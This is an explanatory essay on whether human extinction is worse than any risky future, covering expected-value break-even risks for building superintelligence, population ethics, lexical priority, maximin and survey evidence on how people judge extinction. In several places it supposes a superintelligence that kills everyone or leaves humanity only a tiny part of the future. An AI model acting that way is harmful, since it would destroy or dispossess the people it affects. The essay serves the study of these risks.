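# Whether human extinction is worse than any risky future, and how the answer depends on the value function

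## What is being compared when extinction is called the worst outcome

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Until the nineteenth century, almost nobody in the West believed it could happen. Philosophers and AI researchers now discuss it mainly as a possible result of technology: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in much this way in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he also weighed reasons for speeding up its development against reasons for slowing it down.

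Some people who accept that superintelligence might kill everyone still want to develop it. They argue that nothing is worse than extinction and that humanity is heading for extinction without superintelligence, so even a very dangerous path is worth taking if it might avoid that outcome.

If extinction were certain on the cautious path, came no later there than on the risky one, and were the worst possible outcome, then any chance of avoiding it would be better than none. The problem is that people use the argument's middle step to mean two different things.

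### The species claim and the mortality claim

If the middle step is about the species, it means that humanity will die out unless it builds superintelligence. Bostrom has defended a weaker, related claim. In an interview excerpted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he says he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology, because advanced synthetic biology might kill us, and if it didn't, molecular nanotechnology might.

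If the claim is about people now living, it means that all of them will die without superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

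The mortality claim is almost certainly true, but it does not describe extinction. Everyone alive today can die at an ordinary age while their descendants carry on for a million years. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon; extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives them. So someone who starts from the badness of extinction and then brings in the mortality claim has changed the subject. There may be a good argument about lost years of life, but it needs a separate premise about that loss.

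The species claim does concern extinction, but it may not be true. A commenter on the forum essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* estimates that the risk of literal extinction from anything other than advanced AI is close to zero for the foreseeable future. The commenter thinks many disasters could wreck civilization for millennia, but that the nearest threat other than AI that could kill everyone is a kind of biotechnology that is probably many decades away. Both this view and the opposite one are guesses.

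The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on whether the calculation is made for people now alive or for humanity. Bostrom's simplest calculation for people now alive favours building superintelligence at any risk of immediate universal death below about 97 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a rational gamble for humanity would carry a risk of a few percent, and adds that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept more.

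Bostrom mentions both claims in his introduction but counts only the interests of existing people in his calculations. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

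### The same premise against building

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence also start from the premise that extinction is bad. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November 2026 to halt work on new models. In their complaint, the groups refer to products that "could kill us all". *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* ranks preventing extinction above every other resilience effort, and expects AI to surpass humans in about five years unless the world changes course.

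These people can all agree with the risk-takers about how bad extinction is, and some share their hopes. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object that rushing gets us none of the benefits.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* tries to get from the premise to a ban more directly. It argues that if you accept a risk of extinction today in return for some benefit, you will presumably accept another when the next good offer comes, and the risks will accumulate until extinction is almost certain. The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of surviving is about one in 83 million. The essay concludes that even the first gamble must be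 refused.

This works only if the gambles keep coming at a similar level of risk. If the first carries a 10 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity's chance of surviving them all is about 81 percent, however long the series. A commenter on the essay makes the related point that a successful superintelligence could end the gambles altogether. The essay allows one exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, and another for cases where the alternative is a fate worse than extinction. The first exception makes the dispute about probabilities again, because even someone who accepts the premise has to compare the danger of building superintelligence with the background risk, the chance of extinction if nobody takes the risky path.

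### Value functions, expected value and population ethics

Comparing extinction with a risky future requires a value function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that we can compare outcomes and gambles over them. For example, a tenant's value function might give 10 to a quiet flat near work, 6 to a noisy one and 0 to finding nothing.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the tenant can turn down the noisy flat for a 70 percent chance of the quiet one. The gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, more than the noisy flat's 6. But if finding nothing means sleeping in a car in January, the tenant might value that outcome at −20. Then the gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, far less than 6.

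Finding nothing was the worst outcome both times, and changing only its distance from the other outcomes was enough to reverse the decision. "Nothing is worse than extinction" is likewise a claim about rank, and rank alone does not determine whether a gamble is worth taking. That depends largely on how far apart the outcomes are in value, because these distances help determine the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which a risky path and a cautious one have equal expected value.

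The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives the simplest calculation of this kind. If mathematicians could lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He is multiplying 0.001 by a little more than eight billion. The implied value function gives one unit to each person now alive and nothing to anyone born later. (Mogensen points out that one can write down such expected values without accepting that they are the right guide to choice. That is a further assumption, and a disputed one.)

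Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have another child, and they expect the child to have a life worth living, one whose good outweighs its bad for the person who lives it. On the total view, the world is worse if they decide against it, other things equal, because an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Anyone who wants to put a number on how bad extinction would be has to settle this question, because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

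### Three losses under one name

"Extinction" usually brings to mind a disaster in which everybody dies. Such a disaster combines three outcomes that can occur separately: the early death of some eight billion people, the absence of all later generations, and the end of a biological species.

| What happens | Billions die early | No later generations | The human species ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
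| A disaster kills almost everyone and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone freely stops having children | No | Yes | Yes |
| People slowly give way to digital descendants | No | Depends on who counts | Yes |
| Nobody builds superintelligence and life goes on as before | No | No | No |

Someone who cares only about early deaths will object to both disasters and nothing else in the table. Someone who cares about later generations will also object to universal childlessness, however happy the last people are. Only someone attached to the species itself will object to the digital descendants if their lives are as good as ours. The bottom row is the world of the mortality claim, and none of the three losses occurs in it. People there die at ordinary ages, and their deaths are early only in comparison with the much longer lives that superintelligence might make possible.

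Writers on human extinction do not agree on what its key terms mean. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds that philosophers use "humanity" in many different ways when they discuss its extinction. Benthall (2026) takes the phrase in his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from another writer and complains that it leaves unclear which outcomes are similarly bad. He treats risk as the product of the hazard, the thing exposed to it and how vulnerable that thing is. He notes that the exposure could be as large as all human life from the next decade until the sun burns out. It could also be the people now alive, and the size of the risk changes enormously with the choice.

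The broader term "existential catastrophe" adds to the confusion because it covers both extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. A commenter under *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes a superintelligence that spares humanity but leaves it only a tiny part of the future. The commenter says that someone who expects this could coherently put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90 percent and the chance of extinction at 30 percent.

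### Torres's three families of answers

The philosopher Émile P. Torres sorts the possible answers in *The ethics of human extinction*, a 2023 Aeon essay, and uses the same scheme in later work on superintelligence. Torres first separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent or painful process would be terrible, but people disagree about what the condition adds.

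On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in people choosing not to have children, even if humanity ended as a result. Torres also leans towards these views, but is very concerned about extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the highest possible death toll, and people who knew the end was coming might suffer in ways that no ordinary disaster causes, because they could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on.

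Further-loss views also count the loss of whatever would have come later. Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was far worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because only the last step ends all future happiness and achievement. Mantella (2026), who questions the habit of treating extinction as the "ultimate evil", finds other reasons in Torres's history of the subject, including humanity's unfinished business and its cosmic significance. Mantella also lists the suffering of the last generations, but that is part of the process of going extinct, so an equivalence theorist can accept it too.

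Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a net harm, thinks it would be better if there were no more people. He accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, not because anyone is killed.

Torres tests views about extinction with two imagined worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. A disaster kills 10 billion people in each, leaving no survivors in the second. Equivalence theorists consider the two disasters equally bad. Parfit considers the second much worse. Pro-extinctionists consider both horrible, but the second somewhat less so, because no one remains to suffer later.

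The test makes it harder to treat the opening premise as obvious. On an equivalence view, a disaster that kills 10 billion of 11 billion people is worse, other things equal, than one that kills all 8 billion members of a smaller population, so extinction is not automatically the worst outcome. The premise fits best with a further-loss view, but that view doesn't specify how large the further loss is. Two people who hold it may disagree about almost any actual gamble because one thinks the loss is modest and the other thinks it is astronomical.

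### Extinction compared with what?

Even after choosing a family and a value function, we can't say definitely how bad extinction would be until we describe the alternative. Mogensen compares two possible histories of the world with the same past. In one, humanity dies out at or before some date, and in the other it survives beyond that date. Several parts of this comparison still need to be specified.

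Comparing extinction with survival requires a date. Even if the date is near, humanity could have a very long history after it, so the value of surviving past it depends on how that history is likely to go. Mogensen gives two reasons for choosing a near date: we have more control over survival in the near term, and the present era may be unusually dangerous. The claim that humanity will die out without superintelligence also needs a date. It is very probably true if it means within the next ten billion years, but then it gives us no reason to hurry.

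The comparison also depends on whose survival is at issue. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms and billions of minds running on computers, copied long before from human brains and still psychologically similar to us. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists may count these minds as human but exclude stranger descendants. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future may accept very strange descendants, provided they became strange for good reasons. These puzzles seldom arise when the question is about extinction in the near future, though superintelligence is one of the few things that could make them relevant that early. Mogensen also counts the interests of animals and any other beings that matter morally, some of which could survive human extinction. An engineered pandemic, for instance, might kill every human but spare most other species.

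The last is what happens to the cause of extinction in the history where humanity survives. Mogensen borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young person steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills them. If we compare this with the nearest alternative, in which the bus still hits them and they die of their injuries a few weeks later, they lost only a few weeks of life, which can't be right. McMahan instead imagines that the collision never happened and keeps the rest of the person's life as it was, and Mogensen recommends the same for extinction. To judge how bad it would be if an engineered pathogen killed everyone, we should picture a world without the outbreak, rather than one where some people survive it and something else soon kills them. This works less cleanly for climate change, because some of the warming has already happened and removing the cause completely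 would mean rewriting history.

This measures the loss from extinction. Choosing between policies requires a different comparison, because turning down superintelligence removes only one possible cause of extinction. Comparing the risky path with a future free of all such dangers makes it look worse than it is, while comparing it with certain extinction, as the argument at the start does, makes almost any risk seem acceptable.

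## How the expected-value argument works and where the value of extinction enters

The argument for building superintelligence in spite of the danger goes like this:

1. Humanity can take a risky path, on which it builds superintelligence soon, or a cautious path, on which it doesn't.
2. The risky path ends in extinction with probability p. Otherwise it leads to a future with value G.
3. The cautious path ends in extinction with probability q, the background risk. Otherwise it leads to a future with value S.
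4. Extinction has the same value, X, on both paths, and X is lower than S and G.
5. Humanity should take the path with the higher expected value.
6. The risky path has the higher expected value.

Therefore, humanity should take the risky path.

The fourth premise includes the claim that nothing is worse than extinction, which makes X the lowest of the three values. The sixth premise doesn't follow from the first five, and whether it is true depends on the sizes of p, q, X, S and G. People sometimes skip the sixth premise and infer the conclusion directly from the fourth.

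The premises simplify a great deal by treating extinction next year and extinction in five centuries as equally bad, and by using one average value per path for all the futures in which humanity survives. Futures worse than extinction would need a third branch.

### The break-even risk

The expected value of the risky path is pX + (1 − p)G, and that of the cautious path is qX + (1 − q)S. If we subtract X from both, the risky path is better when

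(1 − p)(G − X) > (1 − q)(S − X).

Each side is now the chance of survival multiplied by how much better survival is than extinction. As long as G is greater than X, we can divide by G − X and rearrange:

p < 1 − (1 − q)(S − X)/(G − X).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, which equals q + (1 − q)(G − S)/(G − X). The risky path can carry the background risk q plus an allowance that depends on the size of the improvement from S to G relative to the distance from X to G.

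Bostrom's figure of about 97 percent comes from setting X to 0, S to 40, G to 1,400 and q to 0. An average person has roughly 40 years left, and could expect 1,400 if they permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent.

Now suppose that success would make the future only 0.01 percent better than the cautious path would, with extinction still valued at 0. The three outcomes rank as before, but the break-even risk falls to 0.01 percent. With a background risk of 10 percent, the break-even risk is about 10.01 percent, nearly all of which humanity would face anyway.

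Lowering the value of extinction has a similar effect. This table keeps Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 and changes only X:

| Value of extinction (X) | Break-even risk if q = 0 | Break-even risk if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| −1,000 | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| −10,000 | 11.9% | 20.7% |
| −100,000 | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

As X falls without limit, the allowance shrinks towards zero and the break-even risk falls towards q. In the limit, the risky path is worth taking only if it lowers the chance of extinction.

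So ranking extinction last does not justify taking risks. The worse someone thinks extinction is, the less extra risk they should accept for a better future. Someone who thinks it is vastly worse than anything else can still favour building superintelligence, but has to argue that p is lower than q. Cures for ageing and a world of plenty add little to that argument unless they make extinction less likely.

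There are two ways to conclude that any risk short of certainty is acceptable. One is to set q at 100 percent, as the argument from certain extinction does. This is fragile, because if q is 90 percent and X is −1,000,000, the break-even risk is only a little over 90 percent. The other is to put S below X and G above it, so that surviving on the cautious path is worse than extinction. The fraction in the formula is then negative and the break-even risk exceeds 100 percent, which means that even certain extinction would be better than the cautious path. But this ordering abandons the premise that nothing is worse than extinction.

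### Rankings, gaps and the zero point

An ordinal value function gives only the order of the outcomes, while a cardinal one also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If we know only that X is lower than S and S is lower than G, the break-even risk could be anywhere between q and 100 percent. We need the ratio of the gaps to narrow that range.

The standard way to get cardinal values comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. We can multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and they will still represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the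 same temperatures.

The break-even risk also stays the same under this rescaling. If we double Bostrom's numbers and add 1,000, extinction is worth 1,000, survival on the cautious path 1,080 and success 3,800. The fraction in the formula is then 80/2,800, which equals 40/1,400. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, derives a critical probability for a consumer facing a personal catastrophe, beyond which no compensation can make up for further risk. This probability is also a ratio of differences in utility, so rescaling doesn't change it.

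Setting extinction at zero is therefore harmless. It doesn't imply that extinction is neutral, just as 0°C doesn't imply an absence of heat. But any statement of how far S and G lie above zero is an ethical claim. Bostrom's numbers imply that extinction is worse than survival on the cautious path only because each person now alive would lose 40 years of life.

Suppose survival on either path would also bring later generations worth another million units. With extinction still valued at zero, S becomes 1,000,040 and G becomes 1,001,400. The break-even risk without background risk is then about 0.1 percent, the same as in the bottom row of the table, because adding a million to both kinds of survival has the same effect as subtracting a million from extinction. If the later generations would instead be 35 times better off on the risky path, as people now alive are in Bostrom's example, the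 break-even risk returns to 97 percent.

The formula also assumes that S − X is a number. Some views about creating new people suggest that a world with future generations can't be compared with a world without them, in which case S − X is undefined and the formula gives no answer. This differs from the two worlds being equally good, which would make S − X zero and any risk short of certainty acceptable. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that when a theory fails to rank two options, it doesn't follow that choosing either would be wrong. But something other than expected value then has to guide the choice.

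### Does the theorem support maximising expected value?

Mogensen argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove the fifth premise, because utility in their sense measures the strength of someone's preferences rather than how good an outcome is. On the standard interpretation, we can work out this utility only from the gambles the person would accept.

If X, S and G are utilities of this kind, we have to know which gambles with extinction a person would take before we can fill in the numbers. We can then use the formula to check whether the person is consistent, but not to tell someone who is undecided how much risk to accept. If the numbers instead measure years of life or total well-being, the theorem doesn't show that we should maximise their expected value. At Bostrom's break-even point, a certain 40 years is exactly as good as a 1-in-35 chance of 1,400 years with immediate death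 otherwise. Many people would take the 40 years, and the theorem doesn't imply that they are irrational.

Mogensen also points out that once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the axioms require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Total well-being doesn't seem to have such limits, so utility can't keep rising in proportion to it. This may not matter when the stakes are small, but it may matter a great deal when the survival of humanity is at stake.

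The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule (discussed by Mogensen) that gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. For a gamble with two outcomes, we start with the value of the worse one and add the gap between the two values multiplied by a function of the better one's probability. A cautious person might square that probability. With Bostrom's numbers, squaring lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to about 83 percent. When success would improve the future by only 0.01 percent, squaring roughly halves the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's example, the gaps between the outcomes affect the acceptable risk much more than this amount of caution does.

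### Giving extinction absolute priority

Some people think that no benefit, however large, could make up for any increase in the risk of extinction. This view gives avoiding extinction lexical priority over everything else. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the idea with the view that one innocent death is worse than any number of mild headaches.

Lexical priority violates continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that at some probability strictly between zero and one, a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for sure. When A is success, B is survival on the cautious path and C is extinction, continuity means that the break-even risk is above zero even without background risk.

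Ordinary behaviour seems to support continuity, at least for single deaths. Smith mentions that many of us would happily drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, although we know the trip could end in a fatal accident. It's less clear that we can infer anything about extinction from this, since nobody has everyday experience of trading extinction off against anything.

Smith shows that lexical priority can't be built into the formula by making X minus infinity. He imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that each cure a deadly disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 percent for one, 1 percent for another and one in a hundred million for the third. If a death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may pick any of them. Likewise, if X is minus infinity, a path with a 1 percent chance of extinction is no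 better than one with a 99 percent chance. The formula can still compare such paths when X is finite, and the break-even risk moves towards q as X falls.

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have a better method, which Stefánsson sets out and criticises. They give each outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the second covers ordinary gains and losses. We choose the option with the higher expected first score and use the second only to break ties. The expected first score is minus the probability of catastrophe, so we choose whichever path is less likely to end in extinction. The formula approaches this same test as X falls without limit.

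Stefánsson uses the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, to show what the lexical rule implies when the catastrophe is extinction. Before the collider's test run in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and Stefánsson thinks the experiment was justified, but he doubts that anyone was entitled to be 100 percent certain it was safe. If going ahead carried any extra chance of extinction, the rule would have required CERN to cancel the experiment, however large the scientific benefits.

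We could amend the rule to ignore risks below some tiny cut-off. But then one more dissenting professor might raise the estimated risk just above the cut-off, making an otherwise acceptable experiment unacceptable however large its benefits. A vague cut-off would keep any single professor from mattering that much, but a planner could then accept a long series of changes, each adding a negligible risk and some benefit, and end up with a plan that the rule ranks below the original. Refusing to choose in the unclear cases avoids this result, but may leave the planner with no permissible option. Smith suggests ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal rather than because they are improbable. Stefánsson replies that an earlier version of this proposal also has a precise cut-off, so it has the same problem as a precise cut-off for risk.

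Rules that tell us to avoid catastrophic risks but make exceptions for small ones have related difficulties, as Stefánsson proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018). Under a rule that ignores small differences in risk, one policy can be preferable to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being preferable to the third. Under a rule that ignores risks below a threshold, planners can't safely judge policies one at a time, because risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

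Another argument starts from small trade-offs along a long line of outcomes, running from a flourishing world down to extinction, each slightly worse than the one before. Most people would accept a small chance of moving one step down in return for a good chance of moving one step up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) show in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that, given some standard assumptions, anyone who accepts all these gambles must also accept some risk of a huge loss for the chance of a small gain.

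Someone who gives extinction lexical priority therefore has to say where in the sequence the small gambles become unacceptable. The natural place is the last step, from a few survivors to none. Stefánsson allows that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, but notes that the difference could also be seen as one of degree, in how many people will ever live. He also cites the philosopher John Broome's argument that nothing that happens to a finite species on a finite planet can be infinitely bad. That argument is less persuasive to anyone who expects humanity to spread beyond the planet.

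Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend their rule partly on practical grounds. They argue that when we can't determine the probabilities and values, a simple rule may lead to better decisions than a calculation with invented numbers. That seems reasonable for many environmental risks, where the cautious option is clearly safer. The argument helps less with superintelligence, because people disagree about whether p is higher or lower than q, and they can't apply the lexical rule until they settle that.

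### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, we choose the path whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is. If extinction is the worst outcome and only the risky path could lead to it, maximin rules out that path even if the risk is one in a trillion.

But the cautious path could also end in extinction, if only because of an asteroid. The worst outcome is then the same on both paths, so maximin ranks them equally, however likely extinction is on each. Suppose extinction were certain on the cautious path and only 50 percent likely on the risky one. The two paths would still tie under maximin, although anyone who wanted humanity to survive would choose the risky one.

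Breaking the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes makes matters worse. The second-worst outcome is S on the cautious path and G on the risky one, so the rule would choose the risky path whenever G is higher than S, no matter how dangerous that path is.

### Extra weight for rare catastrophes

The economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky has tried to find a middle way between expected utility and rules based only on the worst case. *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) defines a way of ranking gambles as insensitive to small-probability events if, for any two gambles, there is a probability threshold such that changing what happens in events less likely than the threshold never reverses the ranking.

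She proves that expected utility is insensitive in this sense whenever utility is bounded. Suppose every outcome's utility is between −K and K. Changing the outcomes of an event with probability ε can then change each gamble's expected utility by at most 2Kε. If one gamble's expected utility is more than 4Kε above the other's, it will still be higher after any such change.

The result is weaker than its name suggests because the critical probability differs between pairs of gambles and shrinks as K grows. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction can therefore change which gamble has the higher expected utility, if extinction is bad enough compared with the other stakes.

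Chichilnisky proposes three axioms. The ranking must vary smoothly with the utilities of the outcomes, it must be sensitive to events of small probability, and it must be sensitive to events of large probability. Expected utility fails the requirement about small probabilities. In *The topology of fear* (2009), Chichilnisky traces this to an axiom of Kenneth Arrow's called monotone continuity, which she proves is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events. Any ranking that satisfies her own axioms has the form

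W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × Φ,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and Φ is a term that responds only to events of arbitrarily small probability. To see how Φ works, imagine an endless list of possible states of the world in which the later states become less and less likely. Φ ignores any finite stretch of the list and looks at where the utilities are heading in the long run.

This makes the criterion hard to apply to the choice between the two paths. A model with a few outcomes and definite probabilities, like the one in the premises, has no infinite tail to which Φ could apply. A later paper, *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*, extends the approach to finite lists of states.

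Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010), in *Asteroids*, apply the axioms to an impact that could wipe out humanity, which they expect about once every 100 million years. They calculate an expected loss of between $500 million and $92 billion, less than the cost of the Chernobyl accident. They conclude that expected value undervalues extinction and that we should spend more on preventing impacts. But they value the damage at about $120 trillion, counting only the loss of everything humans have produced. A reader who finds the result absurd could reject that figure instead of the decision rule, since assigning a much larger loss to extinction would also justify more spending.

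They also report that following the new criterion is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a limit on how bad the worst outcome may be. Such a limit could help with asteroids, where a defence programme might prevent the worst outcome. But when both paths can end in extinction, the limit rules out both if it excludes extinction and neither if it doesn't.

Hammond objects to the axioms because they allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. Normally, if an event can happen in infinitely many separate ways, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those ways. Probability theorists rely on this rule constantly, for example when they use a density curve to find the probability that a quantity falls within some range. Chichilnisky's extra term breaks the rule. Hammond conjectures that a different theory could give enough weight to rare catastrophes without breaking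 it, perhaps by using infinitely small probabilities.

A more basic objection is that expected utility may already give rare catastrophes too much weight. Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, find that with a plausible degree of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the calculation even when its probability is negligible. With low risk aversion, its influence disappears as the probability approaches zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable. In the 2010 version of the paper, they add that most alternatives to expected utility aim to give catastrophes more attention, which could make the domination worse. Their results depend on the shape of the utility function, and Chichilnisky's proof requires that function to be bounded. We have to decide how bad extinction is before we can tell whether expected utility gives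 it too little weight or too much.

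## Extinction valued as the loss of all future lives

On the total view, extinction is far worse than survival because it eliminates all the well-being that later generations would have had, as well as cutting short the lives of the people who die in it. The size of the loss of future well-being depends on how many people would otherwise have lived and how good their lives would have been.

### Parfit's comparison

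Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the war with survivors is greater than the difference between the two wars. The first difference accounts for nearly all the deaths. With a population of 8.2 billion, the war with survivors would kill over 8.1 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would add about 82 million deaths.

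Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors rebuild, even over many centuries, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of human history. Utilitarians would regret the happiness lost through extinction. Others might care more about science, art and moral progress, all of which may have barely begun. So someone can agree with Parfit without accepting the total view, though they need to believe that the surviving 1 percent could recover.

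### How lay people judge the final step

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible. Their main study randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups and asked each participant to rank three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the total catastrophe last then said whether the difference was greater between their first and second outcomes or between their second and third.

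Parfit had guessed right. In the group that read the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 23 percent of those 213 thought the final step was the greater one. The other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future. In the last, they read that humanity, if it survived, would fully recover and enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

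| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those with the expected ranking who judged the final step to be greater*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The American result for sterility is weaker evidence for this because it did not differ significantly from the result for the plain version. The happy-future version also changed several things at once by promising a better future, guaranteeing recovery, and telling participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

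Neglect can't be the whole explanation, since half the British participants who read the reminder still thought the final step was the smaller one. Some of them may not have believed that creating more happy people improves the world. In a separate American study by the same team, participants rated that idea 4.45 on average on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

People who had made reducing existential risk their main cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged the final step greater. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, so many had probably met Parfit's argument before.

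The original team ran the American and Oxford replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys in the United States and China, but these did not repeat the three-outcome test. About two thirds of participants in both countries said that extinction within a century would be bad. Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight social priorities, below healthcare, poverty and education. In one survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction should be the top priority. In a further experiment, a short training course in expected value did not change participants' priorities.

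### Bostrom's estimates of the lives at stake

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives the future could hold. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumes that an advanced civilization could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

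Those people would be minds running on computers, and whether their survival would make up for the end of the human species is a separate question. If we count only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion future lives.

The most cautious figure, which Schubert and colleagues quote from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that each lives for a century. Even on this figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

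These figures describe how many lives the available resources could support, rather than how many there will probably be. Getting an expected number of lives requires multiplying these figures by the chance that humanity uses the resources in this way. The argument also assumes that the lives would be worth living, and that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future. It could not hold with much discounting at a constant rate, because even at 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a life today.

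### Why the total view gives little weight to haste

Bostrom argues that we should concentrate on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible, even if every second of delay means losing trillions of future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

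He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a civilization could flourish until a fixed date a billion years from now and would produce the same value every year. Starting ten million years late would lose 1 percent of that value, and a 1 percent chance of never starting would lose the same amount in expectation. If the civilization has only a 50 percent chance of starting, the delay loses half as much expected value, so a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of never starting is as bad as a delay of 20 million years.

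On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. So someone who holds the total view has almost no case for bringing superintelligence ten years sooner to gain ten more years of abundance if hurrying adds any noticeable danger.

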